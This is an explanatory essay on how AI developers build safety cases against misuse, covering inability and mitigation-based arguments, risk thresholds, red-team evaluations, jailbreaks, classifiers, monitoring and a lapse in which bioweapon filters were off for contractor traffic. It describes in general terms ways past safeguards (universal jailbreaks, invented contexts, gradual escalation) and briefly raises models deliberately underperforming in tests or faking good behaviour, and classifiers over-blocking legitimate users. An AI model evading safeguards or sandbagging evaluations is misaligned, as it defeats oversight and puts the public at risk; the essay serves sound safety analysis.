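# Safety cases that rely on mitigations against AI misuse: how they are built, and how a prepared sketch is completed when a dangerous capability appears

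## What a safety case against misuse is, and when it has to rely on mitigations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, often to satisfy a regulator. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers have recently begun to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

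Part of this work concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by getting its help to break into a power company's network or produce a pathogen. Misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, calls for other arguments. When models were too weak to help much with misuse, a developer could argue from that weakness alone. Some models are now strong enough to help, so their developers have to argue that mitigations such as refusal training, misuse detectors and account bans make misuse hard enough to keep the risk acceptable.

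### Claim, evidence and argument

Writers on AI usually take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted in the ministry's project guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that gives clear, convincing and sound reasons to consider a system safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) adopts the same definition for Google DeepMind.

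The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides a safety case into three parts in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues). A developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Ordinary test reports tend to leave out the argument. For example, a model's score on a chemistry exam is evidence, but someone still has to explain why that score bears on whether a stranger could use the model to make a nerve agent.

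*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how precise the claim can be with an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The paper lists scope as a fourth component, meaning who can access the model, by what route, and with which protections in place. It also adopts two practices from older industries. The claim has to be about an outcome, so "we tested the model with the best available methods" does not qualify. The reader also starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof.

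In offshore oil, a company's right to operate can depend on its safety case. In July 1988, a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, killed 167 people. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation in British waters to submit a safety case to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and after November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation without an accepted one. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. It is harder to say how much of that reduction came from the safety cases themselves. Only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve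 named the public inquiry into the disaster as the main influence.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and critics have long complained that a bad one gives false assurance. AI adds further difficulties. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that aviation and nuclear engineers work with well-specified systems and mostly know how they fail, whereas an AI model's behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt, further training and the software around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that writers of AI safety cases still have reason to use established assurance methods, because frontier AI meets the basic definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could cost lives or serious property damage. These positions are compatible, since engineers'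 methods for setting out an argument probably transfer to AI better than their knowledge of specific faults.

### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to contribute to the harm, even without mitigations. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example for cyberattacks.

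One safety case starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into statements that a test can settle. It first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, it lists the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

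A developer cannot test this on real infrastructure, so Goemans and colleagues replace the attack with proxy tasks. These are mainly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a system built for the exercise. The developer runs the model on these tasks in several set-ups, some fully automatic and some with people using the model as an assistant. If the results show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer can argue that because the model fails the proxy tasks, it would also fail at the attacks they represent, and therefore adds no unacceptable risk by that route.

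Each step in the argument depends on a further assumption. The list of routes has to be complete enough, the exercises have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to have drawn out everything the model can do. Goemans and colleagues write such assumptions into the diagram as side-claims, and add "defeaters", which state how a claim might be false despite the evidence. For novel attacks that nobody can list in advance, they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if something new turns up, so even the purest argument of this kind depends a little on what the developer does later.

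The hardest assumption to justify is that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Testers should also use a version of the model without mitigations that suppress its abilities, since an attacker who obtains the model itself can remove refusal training cheaply. But testers can always try another technique, and Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is enough.

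### When weakness is no longer an argument

Shah and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Developers set these thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, the organisation-wide policies on what has to happen when a model reaches one. An inability argument can justify releasing a model that is below the threshold, but once a model reaches it, the developer needs further safeguards and a different argument.

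In practice, it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. For example, a threshold might be that the model "can help an amateur build a bioweapon", provided the help meaningfully increases the amateur's ability to do severe harm. Somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Testing this directly would be unethical, so the evidence comes from proxies such as exam questions about synthesising a pathogen. Developers also cannot test all the time, so they set a warning point some way below the threshold, with the margin measured in training compute or months, to give themselves time to prepare.

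An inability argument fails if tests show that the unprotected model would help an attacker. When the developer carries the burden of proof, the argument also fails if the tests are inconclusive, because it needs positive evidence that the model is too weak to help.

OpenAI went through both stages with one model within a month. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Because of this possibility alone, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal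 work that did not meet the new controls, and stepped up testing of its safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

### The mitigation-based argument

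*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer can argue at this point. It assumes a model whose pre-mitigation version, which answers every request, would give an attacker meaningful help. The developer then tries to show that the post-mitigation model, the same one with its protections on, poses no more risk than an unprotected model of some lower, acceptable capability would. In numerical terms, the claim is that the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold T with the mitigations in place.

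Shah and colleagues call this a "mitigation-based control safety case". The building blocks they list include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use to catch and stop attempted misuse, and restricting the most dangerous functions to vetted users. They also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals the weights can get around many of the other measures. Most of the evidence comes from a red team, whose job is to find and report ways past the mitigations.

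The reasoning is similar to that of the inability argument. Shah and colleagues treat a capability test as a special case of red teaming, one with no mitigations to beat. In both exercises, people try to get something harmful out of the system, and the developer infers from their failure that outsiders would fail too. If they fail because the model is too weak, the same weakness would stop anyone else, including someone who steals it, at least until somebody builds better tools around it. Mitigations protect only the routes of access they cover, for as long as the developer keeps them running, against attackers no more resourceful than the red team allowed for. The developer therefore has to defend more claims in a mitigation-based case, and the case can become false after release even if nobody changes the model.

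It also has a gap that the inability argument largely avoids. Red teaming measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, and Shah and colleagues concede that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research. If a skilled tester takes forty hours to get one useful answer, that is reassuring, but it is still unclear how many people would put in that much time.

The name "control" comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. Inability means that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and control means that it could not do so given the measures around it. Trustworthiness means that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Deference means that people rely on the word of AI advisers that have earned their credibility. Clymer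 and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as models grow stronger.

Mitigation-based arguments against misuse belong mainly under control, but the fit is loose. In the taxonomy, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks of phrasing that get a model to answer what it should refuse) falls under trustworthiness, and refusal training is one of the first mitigations any developer applies. Researchers also often use "AI control" to mean containing a model that might itself be working against its developer. "Mitigation-based" is the safer label because it covers every measure meant to keep malicious users from getting the help they want, whether inside the model or around it.

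### Sketches, templates and completed cases

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are deliberately unfinished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "sketch" for a best guess at how to write the argument for a particular system, and "template" for a rough argument that others can fill in for their own systems. *Safety cases at AISI* explains that a sketch applies less widely than a template, but its writer goes into detail, guessing where necessary, which gives critics something definite to find holes in.

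A misuse safety case may claim that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. A template leaves the attackers and the team unspecified, while a sketch fills in assumptions about them. In their 2025 sketch about a hypothetical developer, Clymer and colleagues assume a novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. In a completed case, the developer would describe the people it actually hired, what it paid them, how long they worked and what they managed to extract, and would defend the comparison with real attackers.

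It is doubtful that anyone can yet complete a case to that standard. Buhl and colleagues at the institute wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. The open problems they listed included how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. Companies have still built the method into their rules. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case against misuse, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that the company seems to write it after assessing a model's capabilities and would do better to start earlier.

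AI development has moved faster than the method for building these safety cases. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues reported early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause severe harm. A month later, Clymer and colleagues noted that Anthropic had activated ASL-3, a stricter tier of protections, for its latest Claude model. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had deployed at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

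No one could defend that release with an inability argument. OpenAI relied instead on safeguards: further refusal training, classifiers that screen for abuse, stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The refusal rate is evidence for that judgement, but to establish it a developer also has to say who might make requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse, what the answers would be worth to them, and how much harm would follow.

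## The top-level claim and the argument beneath it

To get from a refusal rate to a conclusion about harm, a developer needs a chain of claims, each with its own evidence. Clymer and colleagues set out such a chain in their 2025 sketch. The top-level claim is that an AI assistant, with its mitigations on, does not increase risk in some class X, such as biological weapons, above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

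- The assistant can push risk in class X above T only by helping attackers along one pathway, Y.
- As long as the developer keeps the mitigations running and follows its own procedures, the risk through pathway Y stays below T.
- The mitigations will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is deployed.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning a threshold-based argument, because an estimate of the remaining risk directly supports the safety claim. A developer could instead make a guideline-based argument, showing that it followed a recognised risk-management framework and inferring that the risk is acceptable. This is easier to document, but the conclusion depends on how good the framework is.

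### Setting the threshold T

Developers' safety frameworks usually describe risk in words such as "high" or "critical". Clymer and colleagues start by converting the level of risk a developer accepts into an amount of expected harm, T, such as deaths or financial damage per year. They leave the value of T blank and do not explain how to choose it.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people comes to 0.05 expected deaths a year, and so does a one-in-20-million chance of an attack that kills a million. A developer that considers the larger attack worse than this arithmetic implies has to set a separate limit for it.

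Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, recommend basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, with legal definitions of catastrophic risk as a reference point. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions set the minimum size of the event, but the developer still has to decide what yearly probability of such an event it will accept.

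Some companies' existing thresholds are easier to convert than others. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold already refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so someone has to estimate how much harm that ability would cause. Anterola and colleagues attempt this estimate for cyberattacks, starting from global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That baseline is too uncertain for an extra billion dollars of harm to be visible in crime statistics, so the evidence that risk is below T has to come from a calculation. They found too little evidence to support a number for biological weapons.

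Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly sets no numerical target when it defends the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, because the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". By August 2026, the company was giving rough estimates of the risk of a catastrophe caused by novel biological or chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes estimates from about one in 50 per decade down to one in 20,000, a 400-fold range. If the threshold T falls within that range, the evidence does not show whether the risk is above or below it.

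A numerical target can also rest on a guess. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company called RobotCorp with a target of one in 10,000, and lists as an open objection that nobody derived the figure or assessed how much confidence it deserves. Even so, it is easier to hold a developer to a number than to a word. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and in August it revised that rating to "low". As thezvi points out, no strict definition separates the two ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the revision crossed any limit.

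The top-level claim is about an increase in risk, so the developer also has to say what it is comparing the model with. Clymer and colleagues compare it with a world where nobody deployed the assistant. Anthropic's 2025 report uses a world where attackers had only the tools of 2023. Google DeepMind's framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker mitigations, in which case a new release is less likely to add much risk. This last comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer argued this way, each could point to the others while the total risk kept rising.

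### Choosing the attacker and the pathway

The attacker in the sketch is a novice with little money, and Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Both choices make the rest of the argument easier to make, because a developer can plausibly hire a red team that is better than a novice, and an attack that takes weeks gives the developer time to notice and respond.

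The pathway also has to be narrow enough for experts to list the requests an attacker would make along it, which they could hardly do for a broad category such as cyber offence. Threat modelling starts with such a category and uses the results of capability tests to narrow it to a specific pathway to harm, such as writing a computer virus.

Anthropic's threat model is an example of this narrowing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set aside radiological and nuclear weapons for the time being, because access to materials limits attackers more than lack of knowledge does. It prioritised biological weapons over chemical ones, reasoning that an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale and that someone would probably detect the attacks before they reached it. The threat model covers attackers who have basic technical training and need dozens of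 answers over weeks or months. Anthropic developed these views with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The developer still has to account for the attackers and routes it leaves out. The mitigation tests provide little evidence about these cases, so the developer has to argue that the model is too weak to help much in them. A mitigation-based safety case therefore contains an inability argument, which can stop holding as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, and its only listed mitigation for that threat was to keep monitoring capabilities. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company accepted that its models may give such groups significant uplift. It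 had also rewritten the threshold, which now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise rather than "significantly help". It judged that its models did not meet the new version.

Misuse does not always come from novices. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a news outlet, quotes the company as saying that some of the research involved could help develop vaccines but "could also be used to make the pathogen more dangerous", which sounds like the work of someone with training. Anthropic explained that it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user. If that judgement was wrong, tests of how well the safeguards stopped novices would not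 have revealed it.

### Whether only pathway Y matters

The claim that only pathway Y matters is a completeness claim. It is true only if the developer has not missed any other serious route to harm. If the developer has missed one, harm could come through that route even if the developer measured its mitigations along Y perfectly. The only evidence Clymer and colleagues cite for the claim is "expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results".

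Capability tests are weak evidence for this because they cover only the tasks someone thought to include. They may also understate what the model can do on those tasks. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, estimates that the human participants in one RNA-design test had two to ten times the model's resources. A developer who relied on such a comparison could wrongly rule out a pathway.

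The argument also has a logical gap. In their summary of it, Clymer and colleagues say that the assistant cannot pose risks in class X except by helping novices along Y. In the full version, they say only that Y is the one way the assistant could raise risk above T. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out several pathways exceeding T together. If Y adds 0.6 of T and all the other pathways combined add another 0.6, the total is 1.2 times T, although neither amount exceeds T. The developer can close the gap by allowing Y only part of T and reserving the rest for the other pathways.

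Anthropic's August 2026 report does something similar for misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report separates the risk of harm through eight listed pathways from the risk through unlisted ones, and argues that the second risk is low. The article finds the company's arguments unsatisfying, but the separation at least lets readers see the risk from unlisted pathways and ask what supports the estimate.

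*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that safety cases are a poor tool for finding pathways, because a tidy argument can mask parts of the risk. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who write safety cases look for evidence that a system is safe and unconsciously disregard other evidence. It recommends modeling the risks thoroughly and using the result as an input to the safety case. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach, dividing the whole field of cyber risk into representative scenarios before making any estimates.

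Outsiders can look for missing pathways too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers list pathways themselves and compare their list with the developer's. The case under review assumed that an AI system would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, so one credible pathway that needed neither would have weakened it. The same check would work for misuse if reviewers can see the developer's list. Anthropic's policy requires it to make a compelling case that it has "sufficiently mapped out" the threats, but its public 2025 report says that the details of its threat models are internal. Publishing them could help attackers, so a claim to have covered every weapons pathway probably needs reviewers with confidential access.

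### The claims about the evaluation

The claim that risk through Y stays below T depends mainly on the safeguard evaluation, in which a red team tries to get harmful requests answered, and on a calculation that turns the red team's results into a risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues require each part to be conservative, so that any error makes the risk look larger than it is.

| Claim | Evidence in the sketch | If the claim is false |
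|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers along Y would ask | Expert assessment | The red team measures how hard it is to get the wrong information |
| The mitigations in the test are no harder to beat than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two set-ups, and expert assessment of how many answers a novice can use in a day | Real attackers get more answers than the red team did |
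| Red-team members are on average more competent than novices, with competitive resources and good incentives | Technical credentials, large payments for success, no equity in the company, and at least a novice's resources | Real attackers need less time than the red team did |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is unlikely | The results do not carry over to real users |
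| The estimate of how much time account bans cost an attacker is conservative | A separate red team, and expert adjustment for illegal tactics | Banned attackers return sooner than the developer expects |
| The calculation does not understate risk, either now or over the next month if the mitigations suddenly fail | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Good test results produce a risk estimate that is too low |

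The developer also claims that it will correct a deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards T, and cites its own written policy as evidence.

The claim about test conditions depends on an assumption about how quickly a novice can use the model's answers. In deployment, the developer retrains its defences every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. In the test, it does so every 24 hours or after every three answers that a red-team member obtains, whichever comes first. More frequent patching makes the red team's job harder, so the test could make the defences look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a novice could not use more than three answers a day, whereas a red-team member with a working jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests at once. This is plausible for someone following laboratory instructions, but less so for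 someone using the model to attack computer networks, who might benefit from hundreds of answers in an afternoon.

The comparison between the red team and novices is about averages, but attackers can share what they find. In Anthropic's public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Although the average participant failed, any of those four could have published the method for novices to copy. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. The evaluation must also continue after release, because most jailbreaks for the model would appear then.

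To support the claim that the model behaves normally during tests, the sketch rules out secret tampering with the model's training data because nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. The sketch is supposed to work for any class of harm, but this reasoning may not hold for cyberattacks, where a hostile government might well want to help amateur hackers. The sketch also argues that current models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This is another inability argument, which a developer would have to check again for each stronger model.

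### When the evidence is "expert assessment"

Four of the lowest-level claims in the sketch are supported only by a reference to "expert assessment". They cover the choice of test requests, the assumptions behind the risk calculation, its input numbers, and the assumptions behind the forecast of what would happen if the mitigations failed. If the same few experts made all four judgements, one mistaken belief about how attackers work could affect them all.

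Experts also disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill a person needs to turn written instructions into a working result. The more an expert thinks it matters, the less danger they will see in a model that only gives advice.

A finished safety case would have to document who the experts were, what the developer asked them and how much their answers differed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a study with nine cybersecurity experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert's uncertainty carries through to the final estimate, so readers can see how much of the result depends on that uncertainty. *Defeater Cards* (2026)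 recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind every objection, especially when the developer dismisses it. Reviewers can then see which dismissals to reconsider if circumstances change.

### When one harm can stand in for many

If class X contains many routes to harm, experts cannot write test requests for all of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a conservative "representative harm" instead. For malware, the developer could choose tasks that are particularly easy or close to legitimate programming. If users cannot get the model's help with those, they probably cannot get it for more obviously malicious tasks either.

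The stand-in works only if it is the harm in its class that most easily gets past the mitigations, which can be hard to show because classifiers block some topics more often than others. Before releasing its 2025 protections, Anthropic ran its classifiers on three sets of biology questions. They blocked 100% of an internal set about planning an attack, 72.3% of a virology exam and 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The company expected lower figures on the exam and the public set, since both leave out the most dangerous material. Still, a developer that trained its classifiers on one topic and took its stand-in from the same topic would get a result that overstated how well its mitigations work across the class. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the test requests from the team that builds the mitigations.

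A stand-in can also be too conservative. If it closely resembles legitimate work, the model should help with it, and the test will count that help as a failure even though there is no danger. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

A well-chosen stand-in shows only how hard it is to get the model's help. The developer has to estimate the damage separately, based on the worst harm in the class rather than the harm chosen as the stand-in. The developer also cannot use a slow harm to represent a fast one. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can strike within days, the developer may not have time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

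### Whether the mitigations stay in place

The sketch bases its claim that the mitigations will stay in place on the developer's written commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. If the claim is false, the model may behave for some users as though it had no mitigations, even if the mitigations performed well in the test.

This happened at Anthropic without any outsider's involvement. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often not well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat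 model.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations not attributable to the company's own teams or to deliberate red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic gave the discovery as its reason for suspecting that it had other, similar problems it did not know about. A written commitment could not have revealed this gap, so to support the claim, a developer needs a list of every way people can reach the model and regular checks that the mitigations are running on each one.

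### A narrower claim about universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's published arguments do not use T. The company mainly argues that attackers will rarely have a "highly effective universal jailbreak", one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous domain. In 2025, it expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it had not learned of any public ones since introducing the protections in May 2025, although the jailbreaks that its testers found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

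This claim is much easier to test than one about expected harm. A red team can provide evidence against it with a single working jailbreak, and testing it doesn't require an estimate of how many people want to build a weapon. Anthropic then uses the claim to argue qualitatively that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

That step depends on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and says it is less confident in its protections in that case. thezvi thinks this is quite plausible, because an attacker who is stuck on one problem may need only one good answer. A jailbreak that works on just a few questions could supply that answer even if the narrower claim is true.

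It also leaves out attackers who do not need a jailbreak, such as those who steal the model's weights, misuse an account that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers, or ask a series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic discusses these routes separately and considers them unlikely, but the contractor platforms show that such a list can miss a large group of people.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that governments may not accept the distinction between universal and narrower jailbreaks. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic was also disputing a hacker's public claim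 to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company did not regard this as a real jailbreak.

Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed its own. Its earlier reports treat universality and effectiveness as matters of degree, so a claim that no practical universal jailbreak exists needs a cut-off, just as a claim about risk needs a value for T. The developer has to say in advance what share of the questions a jailbreak must answer, how good the answers must be, and how long it must keep working to count.

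## Choosing the mitigations and stating what each contributes

A developer's claim that risk stays below T, or that universal jailbreaks are rare, is true only if specific mitigations work as intended. For each mitigation, the safety case has to state what it should stop, what evidence shows that it does, how it can fail, and how much it hinders people with legitimate requests. That hindrance affects safety too, because a company will be tempted to loosen a mitigation that drives customers away.

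*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, describes five practices on three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data and then train the model further. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they evaluate models before release and use the results to set release conditions and design the other mitigations. In a safety case, an evaluation counts as evidence about the other four practices, because it does not itself stop an attacker. Beyond these five practices, the argument needs security for the model's weights and society's ability to prevent or withstand an attack.

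There is little public evidence on how well mitigations work outside tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this a key challenge for policymakers and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

### Refusal training

In the sketch by Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains the assistant to follow a constitution, a written set of principles, that forbids helping with pathway Y. This refusal training should stop people who openly ask for something harmful. It adds little to running costs, and a developer can measure its effect as a refusal rate, such as the 91.5% OpenAI reported for Astra.

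However, the model keeps the ability to answer, and it must decide whether to do so based only on what the user writes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that an attacker can therefore invent a respectable context, or begin with milder requests and escalate over several messages. Stricter training also blocks some legitimate users, because a security engineer testing an employer's software may type exactly what an intruder would.

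Some models have safeguards that do little to prevent misuse. Two government institutes, the British UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, either by filtering harmful material out of the training data or by removing the knowledge after training (unlearning). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, groups both under "capability limitation". These methods should work even against someone who gets past every refusal and classifier.

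*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, explains that a model cannot generate information that was absent from its original training unless someone adds it through later training or supplies it as context. An attacker can do either, for example by pasting published papers into the prompt. Filtering training data therefore probably works best against novices, who may not know which papers to look for.

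Filtering also removes useful science. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, describes work from January 2026 that reduced this problem by filtering tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, rather than whole documents. Even so, a developer would have to train a different model to give a vaccine researcher the missing knowledge.

Unlearning is cheaper because it does not require a new training run, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it is still unclear whether unlearning works at scale or survives an attacker's attempts to reactivate the knowledge or retrain the model. Many methods seem to hide knowledge without erasing it. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore not enough, and the developer should also retrain the model as an attacker would and check whether the score rises again.

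### Classifiers and slower monitoring

An input classifier checks each request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the request and the answer together. The output classifier should catch disguised requests, because an answer that explains how to grow a pathogen may be recognisable even if the question was not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a plan from October 2024 in which the output classifier updates its score as the model writes, so users do not have to wait for a check at the end.

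Running a classifier on every message is expensive. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that researchers have cut the cost and the error rate by combining classifiers with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The evidence that classifiers stop determined attackers comes mainly from red teams.

Classifiers can also block legitimate users by mistake. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked most of a virology exam, and virology students have good reasons to ask such questions. Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many conversations. As an invented example, if a service handled ten million harmless conversations a day and its classifier wrongly blocked one in 1,000, it would interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations a day. Staff looking for a handful of real attackers would have to find them among those false alarms.

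Slower monitoring takes place after the model has answered. Because nobody is waiting, the developer can use more computing power and examine an account's whole history. In Anthropic's plan, a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that slower monitoring is far easier than building safety into a model. An analyst may have hundreds of requests to judge from, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent.

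Monitoring cannot retract an answer the model has already given, so it contributes most against attackers who need help for weeks and almost nothing against someone who gets a complete plan in one session. It also requires the company to keep and sometimes read its customers' conversations.

The public evidence about monitoring consists mostly of successes. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts at biological misuse, cyberattacks and surveillance, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). This is good evidence that monitoring catches some attackers. To estimate what share it catches, a developer would need to plant test attackers in its own traffic and count how many its staff find.

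### Identity checks, bans and vetted access

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' sketch verifies users' identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends their account, then warns them, and finally bans them. Staff review the worst incidents and report the users involved to the authorities.

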